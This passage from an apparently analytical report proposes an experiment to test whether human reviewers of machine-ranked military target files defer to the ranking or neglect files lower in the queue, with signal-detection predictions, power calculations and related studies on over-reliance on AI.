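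These findings suggest another reason approvals might decline down a sorted queue. If a machine ranks 20 targets well by confidence, most of its mistakes will be near the bottom. A reviewer might approve the first 11, find an obvious error in the 12th, and then demand more evidence for the other eight. Approvals would fall from the 13th target onwards, as they would if the reviewer had deferred to the ranking from the start.

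If the machine ranks by military value instead, the reviewer may see its worst mistake first. A reviewer who opens the folder on the suspected command post and finds a photograph of a school might well reject the fuel depot too, even though it is the best-identified target on the list.

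## What experiment would tell the two causes apart in an approval queue?

The students who judged documents in ranked and random order didn't know which kind of list they had, and nobody knew which of their labels were right. An experiment with simulated target files could fix both problems. The design below is a proposal, not a published study, and its predictions come from the approval model.

### The files

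Each reviewer judges 40 files in two batches of 20. Each file contains a claim, such as that a building is a missile store, and four tabs of evidence: a satellite image, a location record and two intelligence reports. A file is valid if all four tabs support the claim and invalid if one contradicts it, for example by giving the coordinates of a school across the road.

The researchers write a valid and an invalid version of every file, which differ only in the contradicting detail, and each reviewer sees one of the two. Each batch has ten valid and ten invalid files in random order, with five of each in the top half. Across reviewers, both versions of every file appear equally often at every rank, so the files at the top are no better or easier to judge than those at the bottom.

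Some contradictions should be hard to find. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests which errors people miss. Its 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, though the researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions.

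Reviewers get somewhat less time per batch than careful readers needed in a pilot. The time limit makes some neglect almost certain, so the experiment can show where neglect occurs and how it changes verdicts, but not how common it is in a real headquarters.

### The three factors

The researchers vary three things independently, which gives eight groups.

The first factor to vary is what reviewers believe about the order. Half read that a machine has ranked the files, and the other half read that a machine normally ranks them but someone has shuffled these batches, as in the disclosed-random condition of Fong and colleagues. Everyone must correctly answer a question about the order before starting, because careless reading could affect the results. In the shopping experiment, participants who passed every comprehension check at the first attempt showed stronger rank effects than the rest.

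The order is random in every group, so half the reviewers receive a false statement. The researchers would need an ethics committee's approval and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. Since the ranking is invented, the experiment can show whether people use rank, but not whether they use it too much.

The next factor is the default verdict, which the system applies to files still unanswered when time runs out. It approves these files in half of the groups and holds them in the other half. The instructions should explain that the researchers chose this rule at random, because reviewers might otherwise read it as advice.

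*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested a similar rule in a simulation where one person supervised four armed drones. When the automation acted unless the operator stopped it, performance was best on several measures, but the drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

Approving and holding a file should each take one click, because extra work for one decision may make reviewers favor the other. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was about the same (68%, versus 66% for the others). This looks more like a lenient criterion than a loss of attention. The American rule requiring a written rationale for a nonconcur vote could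 have the same effect.

Finally, half of the reviewers read that the machine ranks files by its confidence that the claim is correct, and the other half read that it ranks them by military priority. Reviewers with shuffled files also read one of these descriptions, but are told that it describes how the machine normally ranks files.

### What each cause predicts

Suppose the reviewers are like the balanced reviewer in the approval model, who approves 90% of valid files and 10% of invalid ones after scrutiny. If attention is the only cause, suppose scrutiny falls from 100% of files in the top half to 83% in the bottom half. If authority is the only cause, suppose reviewers scrutinise everything but lower their criterion by 0.60 at the top. Each arrow runs from the top half to the bottom half:

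| Cause | Groups | Valid files approved | Invalid files approved | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Unanswered files approved | 90% → 92% | 10% → 25% | 2.56 → 2.06 | 0 → −0.35 |
| Limited attention | Unanswered files held | 90% → 75% | 10% → 8% | 2.56 → 2.06 | 0 → 0.35 |
| Ranker authority | Told files are ranked by confidence | 97% → 90% | 25% → 10% | 2.56 throughout | −0.60 → 0 |
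| Ranker authority | Told files are shuffled | 90% throughout | 10% throughout | 2.56 throughout | 0 throughout |

If limited attention is the cause, the results should be the same whatever reviewers believe about the order, and if ranker authority is the cause, they should be the same whatever the default. Reviewers who trust the ranker enough to approve its top files unread would also do so under either default, but they would open fewer tabs and have a lower d′ at the top of the queue than further down.

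If rank means priority, authority should not affect reviewers who understand that an important target may be badly documented. Reviewers who are as lenient towards high-priority files as towards high-confidence ones are treating importance as evidence.

A ranking can also influence what people read. Reviewers who think the top files matter most may spend most of their time on them. This effect would disappear in the shuffled groups, as deference would, but it would reverse with the default because it works through neglect. The two tests together therefore separate four explanations:

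| | Effect reverses with the default | Effect has the same direction under both defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Effect remains when reviewers know the order is random | Limited attention | Reviewers become stricter or more lenient as they go |
| Effect disappears when reviewers know the order is random | Reviewers use the ranking to decide what to read | Ranker authority |

Both causes may well operate at once. If we combine the attention and authority assumptions in the first table, reviewers who think the machine ranked the files by confidence would approve 61% of all files in the top half under either default. In the bottom half, they would approve 58% if the default is approval, a drop of 3 points, and 42% if it is a hold, a drop of 19 points. Researchers who tested only approval by default might conclude that rank hardly matters.

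With both defaults, they can recover the two effects. If S₁ is the change from top to bottom when the system approves unanswered files, and S₂ the change when it holds them, then

effect of authority = (S₁ + S₂) ÷ 2 = (−3 − 19) ÷ 2 = −11 points

effect of neglect = (S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2 = (−3 + 19) ÷ 2 = 8 points.

Neglect cancels out of the average because it raises approvals under one default and lowers them by the same amount under the other. The two amounts are equal here because half of the files are valid and the reviewer makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If reviewers also become stricter or more lenient as they go, the first result includes that change, and the researchers should subtract from it the same average for the shuffled groups.

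### What to record

The main results are the approval rates of valid and invalid files at each rank. One equation can estimate d′ and the criterion from all the verdicts together:

z(probability of approval) = d′ × v − c,

where v is ½ for a valid file and −½ for an invalid one. For the balanced reviewer and a valid file, this gives 2.56 × ½ − 0 = 1.28, which corresponds to 90%. The analysis lets d′ and c vary with rank and between the eight groups, and allows for some reviewers being more lenient and some files harder than others.

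Calculating d′ separately for each reviewer is cruder, because many will approve all or none of the ten files of one type in half a batch pair. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 1 ÷ (2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1 ÷ (2N), where N is the number of items. With ten files, these rates become 5% and 95%, so even a perfect reviewer gets a d′ of only 3.29.

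The software should also record which verdicts resulted from a timeout, which tabs the reviewer opened, and for how long. If someone approves an invalid file without opening the tab with the contradiction, they can't have weighed that evidence. If they opened it and had time to read it, they either missed the contradiction or decided it didn't matter.

Total time per file is a weaker measure. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but they spent the same time on the tables they got right as on those they got wrong (55 seconds). The drop may not have been a loss of attention either, since participants were getting used to the task and all saw the same three tables first.

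Reviewers should also rate the machine's competence at the end of the experiment. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. A similar link in the approval queue would support ranker authority as the cause, but the lack of one wouldn't rule it out.

### How many reviewers

Suppose reviewers approve 25% of invalid files in one half of the list and 10% in the other. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If every judgment is independent, the number of judgments they need in each half is

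n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 97.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve for the 5% significance level and 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The same number would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 75% in approvals of valid files. Limited attention should cause such a fall when the system holds unanswered files.

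Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are more lenient than others. The usual adjustment multiplies n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. Each reviewer judges ten invalid files in each half of the list, so with ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This raises n to about 184 judgments per half, which requires 19 reviewers.

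This is cautious because the adjustment assumes that different people judge the top and the bottom of the queue. Here everyone judges both, so a reviewer's general leniency cancels out when the researchers subtract one rate from the other. If people differed only in leniency, about 87 judgments would be enough. But they probably also differ in how much rank affects them, which increases the number needed. Beck and colleagues planned their experiment with a design effect of 1.25, which would require 121 judgments here.

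A bigger problem is that 184 judgments can only show a rank effect within one group. To attribute the effect to authority, the researchers must show that it is smaller when reviewers know the order is random. That comparison involves four approval rates instead of two, so there is more random variation. If the rates are 25% and 10% in the ranked group and 10% and 10% in the shuffled group, the calculation becomes

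n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 3 × 0.09) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 160,

or about 303 after multiplying by 1.9.

| Aim | Judgments of invalid files in each half of the list, per group | Reviewers per group | Reviewers in all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 25% against 10% in one group | 184 | 19 | 152 |
| Detect that disclosure removes the 15-point difference | 303 | 31 | 248 |
| Detect that disclosure halves it | 1,357 | 136 | 1,088 |

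The last row may be the most realistic, because belief accounted for only part of the rank effect in the shopping experiment. Recruiting more than a thousand reviewers is feasible online but probably not among military analysts. If few analysts are available, the researchers could drop the priority groups and run the other four. They would then need 124 people to detect that disclosure removes the effect.

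The number of judgments needed also depends on how hard the files are to judge. If reviewers approved 18% of invalid files even at their best, as participants did with the easiest errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, detecting a rise to 33% would take 129 independent judgments instead of 97.

### When invalid files are rare

Half of the files in the experiment are invalid, which is probably a far higher share than in practice. Even in the disputed account of Lavender, only about one name in ten was wrong.

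Research on visual search suggests that how often files are invalid matters a great deal. In these experiments, people look for something like a weapon in a luggage scan or a tumour in a medical image. The equivalent in target review is the flaw in an invalid file. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which the thing to find was present 1–30% of the time with searches in which it was present 40–60% of the time. When it was rare, people were much readier to report that there was nothing there. Their criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), with no reliable change in sensitivity. This estimate may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

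Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of misses from 10% to 30–40%. If the balanced reviewer relaxed their criterion until they approved 35% of invalid files, they would also approve more than 98% of valid ones. An experiment in which half the files are invalid would then make reviewers look much stricter than they are at work.

It could also understate the harm from ranker authority. Lowering the criterion by 0.60 raises the approval rate for invalid files from 10% to 25% for the balanced reviewer, but from 35% to about 58% for one who is already lenient because flaws are rare. Rare flaws could also worsen neglect, because according to a leading account of visual search, people who rarely find anything also stop looking sooner.

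Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists.

The criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the thing was. Target reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden a category as its members become rarer, so a reviewer who sees few flawed files might start objecting to minor flaws.

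The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with 10% invalid files. Each reviewer would then judge two invalid files in each half of the list instead of ten. Detecting that disclosure removes the effect would take 88 reviewers per group (704 in all) instead of 31.

Adding known invalid files to a real queue might also help reviewers find the others. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known examples into a search for rare letters and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People missed fewer of the rare letters, but the benefit depended on how often the examples included that letter. Planting files with wrong coordinates might therefore do little to help reviewers find files with a mistaken source.

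### Students and officers

Students or online workers may defer to a machine more than officers do, though they would be the easiest to recruit. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also did, and their evidence of overreliance was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the AI's advice.

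The West Point experiment fits this pattern. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for young members of the public. The cadets were better at the task, but that may not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for accuracy in the practice rounds, attitudes to AI and other factors, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and cadets are not serving officers.

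Scepticism about AI may also help. Cadets were less likely than the public to think AI is more accurate than humans, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the participants with the most favourable views of AI overlooked more of its errors. The researchers should measure these attitudes about a week before the experiment, as Beck and colleagues did, so the questions don't influence the verdicts.

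### Simulated stakes

No simulation can make reviewers feel responsible for a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. But the researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real targeting procedures. Bonuses for accuracy may not help much either. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, with no clear effect.

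Low stakes probably make reviewers less careful, which would exaggerate neglect. The effect on deference is harder to predict, because a reviewer who fears blame might study the top files more closely or might follow the machine's ranking to have an excuse. The direction of each effect across the eight groups should therefore be more informative than its size.

### Learning whether to trust the ranker

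With 40 files and no feedback, reviewers have little chance to learn how good the machine is, so the experiment mainly tests what they assume when they hear that a machine ranked the files. By contrast, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people see the right answer after each decision and so learn how accurate a machine is.

The researchers could add a training phase of several batches in which the ranking is good and reviewers see the right answers. They would then shuffle the files for everyone but tell only some reviewers that the order is now random. What reviewers learned in training would probably last long enough to measure, since participants in the shopping experiment took several tasks to adjust to a secret change.

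One problem with training is that feedback also teaches reviewers how common invalid files are. In visual search, people report a target more readily after a short period in which it is common and they get feedback. The training batches should therefore have the same share of invalid files as the test batches, but with more of them near the bottom.

Two test batches may also be enough for reviewers to notice that the ranking has become useless, especially if the first file they open is plainly invalid. Beck and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring. They made the AI's first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. But nobody told the participants which figures were wrong, and some may not have noticed.
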